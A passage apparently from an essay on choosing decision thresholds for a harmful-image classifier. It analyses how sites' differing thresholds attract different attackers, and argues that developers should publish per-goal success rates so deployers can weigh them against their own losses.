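The threshold a site chooses also affects who attacks the site. A children's site might use a high threshold because a missed image is so harmful, while a forum with two volunteer reviewers might use a low one because it can't handle a long queue. E would rather attack the forum, and R the children's site.

Suppose deployers are evenly split between the two thresholds in the table, and attackers are evenly split between E and R. If attackers picked sites at random, the average loss would be 33.75 per attack. If each attacker picks the site most vulnerable to it, E always causes a loss of 60 and R a loss of 50, so the average is 55. Having deployers use different known thresholds is like choosing each site's threshold at random and then showing every attacker the result. Trolls who will attack any site can exploit this, but attackers who want to attack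 one particular site can't.

This makes a single prior for all deployers misleading, even if it correctly describes attackers as a whole. The forum will attract mostly E attackers and the children's site mostly R attackers, and either site's mix of attackers may change when it moves its threshold. A deployer choosing a threshold should therefore consider the thresholds of similar sites as well as its own costs.

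The developer can't make these choices for every deployer. Suppose one classifier lets E succeed in 10% of attempts and F in 30%, while another has the opposite rates. A deployer who loses 50 from a missed image and 5 from a wrongly blocked one has a worst-case expected loss of 5 per attempt with the first classifier and 15 with the second. For a deployer with those losses reversed, the second classifier is better by the same margin. But if the classifiers differ only by a constant added to one logit, the developer doesn't need to choose between them, because each deployer can add that constant after downloading the weights. The developer would do better to lower both rates together, which no deployer can do by changing a setting, and to publish a separate success rate for each goal. Deployers can then combine those rates with their own losses and their own view of who is likely to attack.
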